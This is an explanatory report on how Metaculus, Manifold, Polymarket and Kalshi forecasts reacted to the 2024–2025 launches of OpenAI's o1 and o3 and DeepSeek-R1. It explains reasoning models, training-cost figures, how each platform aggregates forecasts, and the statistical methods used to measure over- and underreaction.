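# How forecasting platforms and betting markets reacted to OpenAI's o1 and o3 and to DeepSeek-R1

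## What were o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and who was forecasting AI?

OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 are large language models released to the public between September 2024 and April 2025. They were the first widely known reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. DeepSeek is a start-up in Hangzhou, China, that few people outside the field had heard of before January 2025.

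Over the same months, thousands of people were publishing numerical forecasts about AI. Some used Metaculus or Good Judgment Open, websites that collect probabilities from volunteers and score them once the answer is known. Others traded on Manifold, Polymarket or Kalshi, prediction markets where participants buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. These sites keep dated histories of their forecasts and prices, so readers can look up what people expected shortly before and after each model appeared.

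### How a reasoning model works

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An ordinary model usually starts its answer straight away, while a reasoning model first writes working notes, often thousands of tokens long. Each extra token adds computation, and later tokens can draw on the notes written so far. The model can therefore break a problem that is too hard to solve in one go into short steps, catch mistakes and try other approaches.

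OpenAI kept most of its training method private, but DeepSeek published its own in Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each training question, typically a maths problem with a known answer or a programming task with automatic tests, the model writes 16 attempts. A simple program rewards each attempt for a correct final answer and for keeping to the required format. The training algorithm subtracts the average reward of the 16 attempts from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the 16 rewards. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

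This procedure gives the model no examples of good reasoning. Guo and colleagues ran it for 10,400 steps on an experimental version, R1-Zero. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew steadily longer, though the reward did not depend on length.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1's accuracy on AIME rose with the computation used in training and in answering each problem. The plots showed computation on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain took a multiple of the previous computation. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME, against 12% for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's general-purpose model. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised this to 83%, since wrong attempts tend to give different answers from one another. Using a learned scoring function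 to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

Developers who use these models pay for all this text by the token. The most extreme example comes from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, which tested a preview of o3 in December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) compares a run with 6 attempts per puzzle and a run with 1,024. The second used about 172 times as much computation and raised the score from 75.7% to 87.5%. At the prices OpenAI later charged for its o3-pro model, the first run would have cost about $26 per puzzle and the second about $4,560, compared with about $5 for a human solver.

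ARC Prize suggested that o3 searched through many possible chains of thought and used a second model to judge them, but labelled this as speculation. A month later, DeepSeek published a method that reached o1's level without this kind of search.

### The releases in order

| Date | Event | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview and publishes scores for the unreleased o1 | ChatGPT subscribers and selected developers |
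| 5 December 2024 | OpenAI releases the full o1 | ChatGPT subscribers |
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI announces o3 | Outside testers only |
| Late December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3, the base for R1 | Anyone |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | Anyone |
| 31 January 2025 | OpenAI releases o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper relative of o3 | ChatGPT users, including free accounts |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI releases o3 | ChatGPT subscribers and developers |

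OpenAI twice published scores for a model well before the public could use it. The September announcement led with results for o1, but the public got o1-preview, which solved 44.6% of the AIME problems in a single attempt, compared with 74.4% for o1. The gap was longer for o3. OpenAI presented its scores in December 2024, including a record on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and released a model called o3 four months later. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released model was not the version ARC Prize had tested.

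This matters to forecasters because every question on these platforms has resolution criteria, the written rules for settling it. A question about the best score anyone reports by the end of 2024 and one about the best score of a publicly available model can resolve differently on the same news.

The gains were also uneven. In OpenAI's tests, human graders comparing anonymous answers preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some ordinary writing tasks. A large gain in exam scores would therefore not necessarily bring a large gain on leaderboards that rank models by users' votes.

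### What was new about R1

DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 as having "Performance on par with OpenAI-o1", which was close to true on the published benchmarks. Guo and colleagues report that R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME math exam, against 79.2% for o1, and had a rating of 2029 on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, against 2061 for o1. R1 trailed o1 by 71.5% to 75.7% on graduate-level science questions and was far behind on a test of obscure facts, with 30.1% against 47.0%. The o1 figures are OpenAI's own, because DeepSeek's researchers had trouble accessing the model from mainland China.

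In *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, from early 2025, the research group Epoch AI counted 11 rows in the same table with scores for both o1 and R1. o1 wins six of them, though two of those six are the same Codeforces result, given once as a rating and once as a percentile. Epoch AI still expected o1 to be slightly better overall, because companies tend to publish benchmarks that make their own models look good. R1 matched o1, the best reasoning model OpenAI was selling, but OpenAI had announced a better one, o3, a month earlier.

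R1 and o1 differed more in how people could access them. DeepSeek published R1's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone download, alter and sell them. It also released six smaller models trained on R1's output. OpenAI offered o1 only through its own services and hid the model's raw chain of thought from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

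R1 was also about 27 times cheaper to use than o1. VentureBeat's *Open source DeepSeek R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1* listed o1 at $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, and R1 at $0.55 and $2.19. Epoch AI attributed most of the difference to profit margins, with OpenAI charging a large markup and DeepSeek selling at close to cost. The price gap was therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek could run such a model 27 times more efficiently.

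The cost of training caused more confusion than any other figure. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published before R1 was released, put the cost of training V3, the general-purpose base model, at $5.576 million. Many people took this to mean that DeepSeek had built R1 for less than $6 million. The figure covers 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Nearly all of those hours went to pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. DeepSeek stated in the same passage that the figure excludes earlier research and all trial experiments. It also excludes salaries and treats the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them.

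Turning V3 into R1 cost extra, and in January 2025 nobody outside DeepSeek knew how much. Epoch AI estimated about $1 million. That September, DeepSeek reported 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 rate, in supplementary material to a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in *Nature*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* correctly adds this to the roughly $6 million for V3.

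The January figure was about right for the final training runs. Epoch AI checked it against the model's size and the amount of training text and found no sign that DeepSeek had understated it. The mistake was comparing it with the whole budget of an American laboratory. According to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, investors dumped technology shares in late January over the prospect of cheaper models. No training cost for R1 itself had been published at that point.

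### How each platform arrives at its number

Metaculus asks people for probabilities and combines them into a "community prediction", which it describes as a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The site numbers all standing forecasts from oldest to newest and gives forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n. On a question about a date, each person enters a probability distribution over possible dates, and the site merges these into one distribution and displays its median. For example, on 2 March 2025 Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had 1,581 forecasters and a median of October 2026, with the middle half of the probability between September 2025 and May 2029.

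If all 1,581 of those forecasts were still standing, the newest 54 or so would carry half the total weight under this weighting. A few dozen people who revise their forecasts on the day of a launch can therefore move the displayed date, even if some 1,500 others have not looked at the question in months.

The community prediction can also move when there is no news and nobody has changed their mind. In an example from Metaculus, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, so the community prediction is 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, it becomes 50%.

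The Metaculus community prediction weights forecasts by recency but not by the forecaster's track record. Metaculus also used to publish a second figure that gave more weight to people with good track records, but retired it in November 2024. On questions that resolved in 2021, the second figure was only slightly more accurate, with an average Brier score (a measure of error, where lower is better) of 0.107, against 0.108 for the community prediction.

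The probability shown on a Manifold market is a price. People bet mana, a play currency that Manifold says nobody can convert into cash. According to CryptoSlate's *Manifold Predictions Review*, a bet first fills any standing offers from other users, and the rest goes to an automated market maker, a formula that always quotes a price. The formula uses a pool of YES and NO shares and, according to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, keeps a weighted geometric mean of the two share counts constant. For a market that opens at 50%, this means keeping the product of the two counts constant.

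Suppose the pool holds 100 shares each of YES and NO, and someone bets 50 mana on YES. The market maker turns the bet into 50 YES and 50 NO shares and adds them to the pool. It then gives the bettor YES shares until the number of YES shares in the pool times the number of NO shares is back to 10,000. That leaves 150 NO shares and about 67 YES shares. The price of YES is the number of NO shares divided by the total, so it rises from 50% to 69%. If the pool had started with 1,000 shares of each kind, the same bet would have raised the price only to 52%. The starting pool comes from the fee paid by the question's creator, according to EA Forum's *Manifold Markets*. Little-known questions therefore tend to have small pools, and a 19-point jump on one of them may come from a single 50-mana bet.

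Polymarket and Kalshi use real money and order books, which are lists of offers to buy or sell at stated prices that other users can accept. A YES contract pays $1 if the event happens, and a NO contract pays $1 if it doesn't. If one person buys YES at 5 cents and another buys NO at 95 cents, together they have put up the dollar that the winner will collect. Neither platform uses a formula to trade automatically with users, so there may be hardly any offers when few people are interested.

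### How 5 cents becomes 5%

Manifold explains how stakes reveal odds with an example of two people who disagree about an election. One stakes $70, the other stakes $30, and the winner takes the $100. The first person needs at least a 70% chance of winning to break even.

The same logic works on an exchange. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if DeepSeek tops a certain leaderboard at the end of the month trades at 5 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is 8% buys YES, expecting an average payout of 8 cents. A trader who thinks it is 2% buys NO for 95 cents, expecting an average of 98. Buying YES pushes the price up and buying NO pushes it down until the two balance, so people read a price of 5 cents as a probability of about 5%.

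A contract's price only approximates the probability traders assign, and the imprecision matters most when the price is close to 0 or 100 cents. Suppose YES is priced at 5 cents and the exchange charges 1 cent per contract. YES then costs 6 cents with the fee and attracts only people who put the chance above 6%. NO costs 96 cents and attracts only people who put it below 4%. Anyone in between has no reason to trade, so the price fits any belief from 4% to 6%. At a price of 50 cents, the same fee would give a range of 49% to 51%, where the difference hardly matters.

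Thin trading widens the band. If the highest bid is 2 cents and the lowest asking price is 8 cents, a website may well display the midpoint, 5 cents, even though nobody has traded at that price. One small purchase at 8 cents then looks like a 60% jump in price.

Traders also give up interest on money tied up in a bet, and over long periods this can be the largest effect. Suppose a contract runs for a year and a savings account pays 4%. A trader who is certain that the event will not happen could buy NO at 97 cents and gain 3 cents, but the savings account would pay 3.9 cents on the same money with no risk. The trader therefore stays out, and if a few people enjoy buying long shots, YES can stay at 3 cents even when every informed person puts the chance at zero. For the same reason, YES on a near-certain event can stay at around 96 cents. Exchanges that pay interest on staked money reduce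 the problem. Even so, a move from 4 cents to 2 on a year-long contract may reflect interest rates or the time left more than anything an AI lab did.

### Who takes part

Metaculus forecasters don't bet money. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* lists their rewards as places on accuracy leaderboards, medals, cash prizes in some tournaments, and the satisfaction of being right. Metaculus says its community has thousands of members and a particular interest in AI, biosecurity, climate change and nuclear risk. Moderators review each question before it goes live, and the community prediction excludes bots by default. Good Judgment Open, whose parent firm grew out of the political scientist Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, works similarly.

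Manifold lets anyone write a question and its resolution criteria, so it covers AI very widely, but the wording is sometimes loose. Users bet with play money called mana. *Play Money And Reputation Systems*, a post on *Astral Codex Ten*, a blog with a large following among forecasters, argues that people work to earn mana because a large balance serves as a reputation, since people mostly build one up by predicting well. Users can also buy mana with real money, which makes a balance a less reliable sign of skill, but Manifold also displays trading profits, which can't be bought.

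Polymarket and Kalshi attract people who want to make money and may have no special interest in AI. Kalshi is a federally regulated exchange in the United States. Polymarket takes bets in a dollar-linked cryptocurrency and formally barred American residents during the months this report covers.

Traders' influence on all of the markets depends on how much they bet, so one trader who bets heavily can outweigh a hundred cautious ones. On Metaculus, that trader would have one forecast among many. The markets react faster, though, because anyone who notices that a price is out of date can profit by correcting it. An out-of-date forecast on Metaculus stays in the median until its owner updates it or enough newer forecasts outweigh it. A community prediction that has not moved a week after a launch is therefore weaker evidence of a considered judgement than an unchanged price on a busy market.

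## How can a reaction to news be measured in a forecast?

The usual method is an event study, which compares a number shortly before some news with the same number afterwards. Economists mostly do this with share prices and bond yields, but it also works for any forecast with a dated history. Readings just before and just after the news show the first reaction, and a third some weeks later shows whether it lasted.

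In an invented market on whether some AI milestone will happen by a deadline, the price is 20% the day before a big launch, 50% the day after and 30% five weeks later. The first reaction is a rise of 30 points, and the later fall of 20 points seems to undo two-thirds of it. Someone who looked only at the first and last readings would see a rise of 10 points and miss the larger rise and fall in between.

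### How wide should the window be?

The time between the first and last readings is the event window. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies how US government bond yields responded to 30 AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. To tell good news about the pace of AI from bad, it uses the change in the median on a Metaculus question about the date of the first general AI system. Its event window runs from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after. The median moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13.

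A wide window gives slow forecasters time to update, but it also lets in unrelated news. The choice of window can change the result. With 15 trading days on either side, Andrews and Farboodi found a rank correlation of 0.61 between the forecast revisions and the changes in ten-year inflation-protected bond yields. With 30 days on either side, it was 0.22.

A narrow window can miss a delayed reaction. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but investors did not sell off Nvidia shares until 27 January. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) lists R1 among its events and uses three windows. Two end one trading day after a release, and the third ends five trading days after. Only the third includes the sell-off.

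It also helps to know how much a number usually moves without major news. Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same calendar years and measured bond yields around those dates too. A six-week change in a Metaculus median needs to be compared with changes over randomly chosen six-week periods, because the median also drifts in ordinary weeks.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) applied the 15-day window to 47 releases, including o1, R1 and o3. But both studies use the Metaculus median to help explain bond yields, and neither treats 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3, as an event. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) examines how inflation forecasts on Kalshi absorb news, and *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) does the same for Kalshi's basketball markets. None of these four studies measures how prices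 on AI questions respond to a new model.

### Percentage points and log-odds

A change of ten percentage points can be small or large, depending on the starting probability. Going from 50% to 60% is modest, but going from 2% to 12% cuts the odds against an event from 49-to-1 to about 7-to-1.

A reaction to news can be measured as the change in the forecast's log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the forecast probability. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.25. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the news is if the event is going to happen than if it isn't. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the same evidence adds the same amount to the log-odds wherever the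 forecast starts.

Here is what happens to different forecasters who see news that is three times as probable if the event is coming:

| Before | After | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.6% | +8.6 | +1.10 |
| 50% | 75% | +25 | +1.10 |
| 90% | 96.4% | +6.4 | +1.10 |

All the forecasters learned the same thing, but the one at 50% moved about three times as many percentage points as the others. In the invented market, the log-odds go from −1.39 to 0 and then to −0.85, so the later fall undoes 61% of the rise, compared with 67% when both are measured in percentage points.

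Log-odds magnify noise near 0% and 100%. A move from 1 cent to 2 cents counts about as much as one from 50 cents to 67 cents, even if a single small trade or a fee caused it. It is safer to look at the change in percentage points as well, and to distrust a reaction that shows up only in log-odds on a very cheap contract.

A forecast already near 100% has little room to rise in response to news. Andrews and Farboodi also looked at a Metaculus question on whether human-level AI will arrive before 2040. The forecast was consistently above 95% by the autumn of 2023 and then stayed flat around most releases, which is only weak evidence that those releases failed to impress forecasters.

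### Why a good forecast has no predictable direction

A forecaster who says 40% today but expects to say 50% next week already has reason to think the event is more likely, and should say 50% now. A rational forecast therefore equals the average of the values it might take next, weighted by their probabilities. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale.

The rule allows a forecast to move, and to be more likely to move in one direction than the other. A well-calibrated forecast of 90% will end at 100% nine times out of ten and at 0% the other time. The single fall of 90 points balances the nine rises of 10 points each.

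Reactions can be judged without knowing what the right forecast was. If forecasts on many questions jump after launches and then regularly move back, the jumps were too big, and if they regularly keep moving in the same direction, the jumps were too small. Either error is plausible, because *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) finds that people read too much into weak evidence and too little into strong evidence.

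### The movement test

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, built a test on this rule. They measure a forecast's movement as the sum of its squared changes. They measure uncertainty as p(1−p), where p is the forecast probability, so uncertainty is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. No uncertainty is left once a question resolves, so the expected movement from the first forecast to resolution equals the initial p(1−p).

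If a forecast goes from p to q, the movement is (q−p)² and the reduction in uncertainty is p(1−p) − q(1−q). Subtracting the second from the first leaves (2p−1)(p−q). A rational forecaster's q equals p on average, so this difference averages zero, and movement equals uncertainty reduction on average.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with a forecast that two coin tosses will both land heads. The forecast starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, it drops to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 0.0625. If the first coin lands heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a movement of 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

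Now suppose the invented market resolves No, so its path is 20%, 50%, 30%, 0%. The changes are 30, 20 and 30 points, and the movement is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.22. The initial uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The movement is 37.5% more than expected, which looks like overreaction.

It proves nothing, because the equality holds only on average. Half the time in the coin example, a rational forecaster moves two-thirds more than expected. Augenblick and Rabin calculate how much movement in a single path is needed to reject rationality at the usual 5% level. For a forecast that starts at 20%, their formula gives about 2.18, roughly ten times the movement of the invented market. Too little movement in a single path can never reject rationality, because some rational forecasts barely move for most of their duration.

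The test needs many questions. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using it only when total movement in the data is at least 3, which takes about 19 questions that start at 20%. Ideally the questions are unrelated, because ten markets that all jump on the day of the same launch are closer to one observation than to ten.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to over three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. Prices for sporting events on Betfair, a large betting exchange, moved by about the right amount once the researchers removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

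*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) shows that random error in the readings can make even a rational agent seem to overreact, so it is important to remove noise. Each step between readings adds twice the variance of the error to the measured movement. If a price has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, daily readings add 0.0008 a day. After 200 days that comes to 0.16, as much as the initial uncertainty in the invented market.

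The test also can't detect any error in a step that starts at exactly 50%, because it detects a tendency to drift back towards 50%. Augenblick and Rabin say that if an overreaction is corrected in the next period, a simpler and probably better test is to check whether a rise tends to come before a fall. That is the pattern to look for after a product launch.

The test also doesn't work on forecasts of a date. Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, which limits how much they can reasonably move, but dates have no such limits. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any path of expected values, however erratic, could be typical of some rational forecaster. Testing a date forecast requires the whole distribution, or at least the probability that the event happens by a fixed deadline.

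### A reversal or just the passing of time?

Many AI questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date. As long as it hasn't happened, the probability should fall, because less time remains. This is deadline decay, and on a chart it can look just like a reversal.

In the simplest model, the event has the same chance of happening in every remaining week, which statisticians call a constant hazard. If the probability is p now, the forecast when a fraction f of the time is left should be 1 − (1−p)^f, provided that the event has not happened and forecasters have not changed their minds.

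Suppose the invented market had ten weeks to run when it reached 50%. Five weeks later, half the time is left, and the formula gives 1 − 0.5^0.5, or 29%. The actual price is 30%, so the apparent reversal is entirely deadline decay.

| | Price | Weeks left | Implied chance per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | 20% | 10 | 2.2% |
| Just after | 50% | 10 | 6.7% |
| Five weeks later | 30% | 5 | 6.9% |
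| Five weeks later, if traders had dismissed the launch | 11% | 5 | 2.2% |

Traders still consider the event about three times as likely in any given week as they did before the launch. If they had decided the launch was irrelevant to the event, the price would be about 11%.

Deadline decay is consistent with the rule that prices shouldn't move predictably. In the week after the launch, there is a 6.7% chance that the event happens and the price goes to 100%, and a 93.3% chance that it doesn't and the price falls to 46.4%, so the average is still 50%. The fall is predictable only for someone who already knows that the event won't happen that week.

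The slide also changes the movement score. If the price follows the formula down to zero and someone records it every week, the ten steps add only 0.026 to the 0.09 from launch day, for a total of about 0.12, below the expected 0.16. Recording the price more often turns an apparent overreaction into an apparent underreaction, which is another reason not to infer either from a single path.

The daily chance of an event is often not constant. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, studied groups of Polymarket contracts that ask the same question with different deadlines. On 21 February 2026, a contract on a US strike on Iran by 28 February traded at 20 cents, and one with a deadline of 31 December traded at 75. With a constant daily chance, 75% by the end of the year would imply only about 3% by 28 February. Traders evidently thought the danger was concentrated in the near future.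 Similarly, when an AI company has hinted at a release date, the chance of a release is concentrated around that date, so a quiet week then should lower the forecast by more than the constant-chance formula implies.

A second contract with a later deadline helps separate the two explanations. If the near contract falls while the far one holds steady, traders probably still expect the event, only later. If both drop sharply at once, traders have probably changed their minds about whether it will happen. Such pairs give better evidence about whether traders expect the event than about when they expect it, because Fan and colleagues found that only about an eighth of the information in these prices concerned timing.

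Time decay can also raise a price. Suppose a contract asks which company will have the top-ranked model at the end of the month. Each day without a strong new rival leaves less time for one to appear, so the leader's price gradually rises even without news in its favour.

Median dates have a similar problem because they can move later without any news. A forecaster who gives an event the same chance every month will always put the median the same distance ahead, so over a six-week window it moves six weeks later. Some of the 13 releases that Andrews and Farboodi count as bad news for AI progress may have only coincided with this drift.

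### What else can move a forecast, or keep it still

A launch moves a forecast only to the extent that it is a surprise. Suppose traders see an 80% chance that a strong model will launch next week, and the price would be 60% if it does and 20% if it doesn't. The price is then already 52%, so the launch adds only 8 points, even though the price would be 40 points higher with the model than without it. Information often gets out before a launch. Andrews and Farboodi note that the British and American AI safety institutes tested o1 before its release, and Björkegren points to a Polymarket contract on the week of GPT-5's release that began to rise four days before the model came out. Starting the measurement window a couple of weeks before the launch captures some of this early movement, but also more unrelated news.

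A launch brings in newcomers, who may be more excited about AI than the people who were already forecasting. The combined forecast can then rise even if no individual has changed their mind. Surveys have the same problem. The AI Digest survey was open when OpenAI announced o3, and different people answered before and after the announcement. The cleanest comparison uses only people who forecast both before and after the news, but that requires individual records.

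Metaculus's median includes out-of-date forecasts, so it may climb for weeks after a launch as forecasters return one by one to update them. On a chart, the reaction appears to keep growing, even though forecasters may be responding only to the launch and not to any later news.

In a thinly traded market, a single small bet can move the price. Anyone who picks the markets that jumped most on launch day will include many of these, and will find that big jumps tend to reverse because of how the markets were chosen. Choosing the questions before looking at their charts avoids this. Prices can also react slowly when trading is thin or traders are inattentive. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* suggests that even basketball prices may adjust gradually to what everybody can see on court. High trading volume doesn't guarantee a well-informed price either, since Fan and colleagues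 flagged 13.8% of the shares traded in the markets they studied as wash trades, which leave the traders' positions unchanged.

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that the accuracy of Kalshi and Polymarket prices as probabilities depends on the topic, the time left and the size of the trades. Prices in political markets, for example, are often too close to 50%. If prices in AI markets have the same bias, a launch changed traders' minds more than the prices suggest.

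**Changed wording.** A question's author may clarify its resolution criteria after a launch, for instance by ruling that scores from an unreleased model count. The price can then jump because the criteria have become easier to meet. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) gives an idea of how common vague wording is. Of 32 Polymarket markets linked to suspected insider trading, 14 depended on terms such as "strike" or "custody" that were too ambiguous to classify.

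When several events happen close together, it is hard to tell which one moved a forecast. This problem is severe for o3, because a window of 15 trading days either side of its announcement on 20 December 2024 also contains the releases of the full o1, DeepSeek's V3, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Google's Gemini 2.0. Andrews, Farboodi and Björkegren assume that the effects of overlapping releases add up and that each release follows the same average pattern. That is reasonable for an average over dozens of releases, but it can't separate o3's effect from the rest of that December's movement. Daily data help more than this method if a forecast was flat until the 20th and jumped that evening.

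The measured reaction can depend on the exact time assigned to the news. Nechepurenko tried to measure how much of a price's eventual move came before the public learned of an event. The calculation was possible for 88 markets, but the results were stable for only 12 of them when the assumed time of the event shifted by up to a day.

### What records survive

Each platform's chart shows the combined forecast or price over time. It is the best source for the size and date of a movement, but it usually doesn't show who caused it or why. For example, a five-point rise in a Metaculus median could come from many regular forecasters making small changes or from a few dozen newcomers adding higher forecasts.

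Polymarket has left the fullest record, because it settles every trade on a public blockchain. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) collects all trades on the platform's first exchange from November 2022 to April 2026, a period that includes the launches of o1, o3 and R1. Each record includes the price, the size and the accounts on both sides, so researchers can check whether a price jump came from one buyer or hundreds. However, someone with several accounts will look like several traders.

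Polymarket matches orders off the blockchain and records only completed trades on it, so the blockchain doesn't hold the offers that nobody accepted. Without those offers, it is hard to know how much money it would have taken to move a price. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) uses a detailed archive of the order book, but that archive covers only 52 days, from February to April 2026, so it can't be used to study January 2025. Small markets can be even harder to study. Nechepurenko found that a standard tool for querying Polymarket data returned no trade history for markets with less than about $50,000 in volume.

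Where a platform's history is missing or hard to read, researchers can use captures, which are dated copies of a question page stored by a web archive. A capture shows the forecast on that day, often with the number of forecasters. It also preserves the question's wording, which makes it the best check on whether the criteria later changed. But captures come at irregular intervals. If one from early December shows 30% and the next, from mid-January, shows 45%, the forecast may have jumped on the day of the o3 announcement, climbed steadily for six weeks, or risen to 60% and fallen back to 45%.

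## What did o1 change in forecasts in the autumn of 2024?

The dated forecasts that are easy to recover show no clear jump when OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. Forecasters may still have reacted to it. Almost no question has known forecasts from both just before and just after the launch, and several of the available forecasts come from thinly traded markets or from questions to which better reasoning was barely relevant.

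### What o1-preview scored

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt per problem | 12% | 44.6% |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 13.4% | 56.7% |
| GPQA Diamond, one attempt | 50.6% | 73.3% |
| Codeforces, percentile among human competitors | 11th | 62nd |
| ARC-AGI-1, semi-private puzzles | 5% | 18% |

GPQA Diamond is a set of very hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The unreleased o1 scored 77.3% on it, and OpenAI reported that it was the first model to beat the PhD-holding experts it had recruited to answer the same questions. o1-preview, which people could already use, achieved about 85% of o1's gain over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, but only about half of its gain on AIME.

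o1's result on ARC-AGI-1 was much less impressive, and it gave people betting on when AI would solve the test little reason to change their forecasts. The test uses grid puzzles in which a system must infer a new rule from a few examples. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published the day after the launch, reported that o1-preview solved 21.2% of the public puzzles, against 21% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. o1-preview took 70 hours to work through 400 puzzles, while Claude took 30 minutes. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had already reached 43% by having GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each puzzle and checking them against the examples.

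OpenAI trained a special version of o1 for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. With the 50 submissions per problem that human contestants get, it scored 213 points and ranked in the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. The answer to a forecasting question on whether AI would win gold at such a contest could therefore depend on how many submissions were allowed.

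### What the AGI and mathematics questions show

The Metaculus question on the date of the first weakly general AI system is the most natural place to look for a reaction. The earliest recoverable copy from after o1-preview's launch dates from about 21 December, 100 days later, when the question had 1,554 forecasters and a median of 11 December 2026. OpenAI had also released the full o1 and announced o3 by the time of that copy, so the median doesn't show the effect of o1-preview alone.

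A second Metaculus question, Tamay's *Will AI progress surprise us by predictions of AGI jumping sharply?*, offers weak evidence. As of 20 October, 526 people put the chance of such a jump at 80%. The question was still open five weeks after the launch, so o1 had apparently not caused a jump big enough to settle it. But a large median can shift by several months without meeting a demanding definition of "sharply".

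A cruder measure was Manifold's monthly poll on whether weak AGI already existed. Before September 2024, a third of respondents thought it did, and the trend pointed to a majority by February 2025, according to Manifold. Because the poll left "AGI" undefined, its results would have been sensitive to changes in mood, but without a reading from after o1's launch, they can't show whether the model changed anyone's mind.

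One mathematics market had risen, but for a different reason. In *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024), a column on prediction markets published four days after the launch, Astral Codex Ten's author first attributed the rise to "Strawberry", OpenAI's code name for the project behind o1. He then noticed that the rise dated from July, when a Google DeepMind system came just short of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The column mentions no market that moved because of o1, but it discusses only a handful, so others may have moved. No dated prices for Manifold's coding questions are available to check this.

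### Bets on the leading company

Several platforms asked which company would top Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Metaculus' question *Will a ChatGPT model be ranked #1 overall* (2024) opened on 16 September and closed a day later. Its 28 forecasters gave a ChatGPT model a 79% chance of being first at the end of the month, and the question resolved Yes.

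Other forecasts made the same day cast doubt on whether that figure reflects confidence in o1. The matching question on Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, stood at 38%, the one on Google's Gemini at 35%, the one on Meta's Llama at 18% and the one on Claude at 14%. With the OpenAI forecast, the five add up to 184%. The leaderboard allows ties, but these numbers would make sense only if forecasters expected nearly two of the five families, on average, to share first place.

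Many of these forecasters may have been bots. Metaculus was then running a tournament for bots, which it said had over 300 yes-or-no questions, each open for 24 hours. The five questions fit that format, and their settings included bots in the forecast. All five opened after the launch, so they can't show whether it changed forecasts.

o1-preview joined the leaderboard later in September, and here the record has a two-month hole. The next dated forecast is from 14 November, in Manifold's *Until what date will an OpenAI model hold the top position*. Traders put the chance of OpenAI leading without a break until 1 December at 35%, and until 1 February at 48%. This is impossible, because a company that leads without a break until February must also have done so until December. A trader could have bought YES on December for 35 mana and NO on February for 52, and been certain to get at least 100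 back for 87. Only 19 people had traded in the market, and none of them had closed the gap. When prices can be this far out, a reaction of five or ten points to a new model would be hard to tell from noise.

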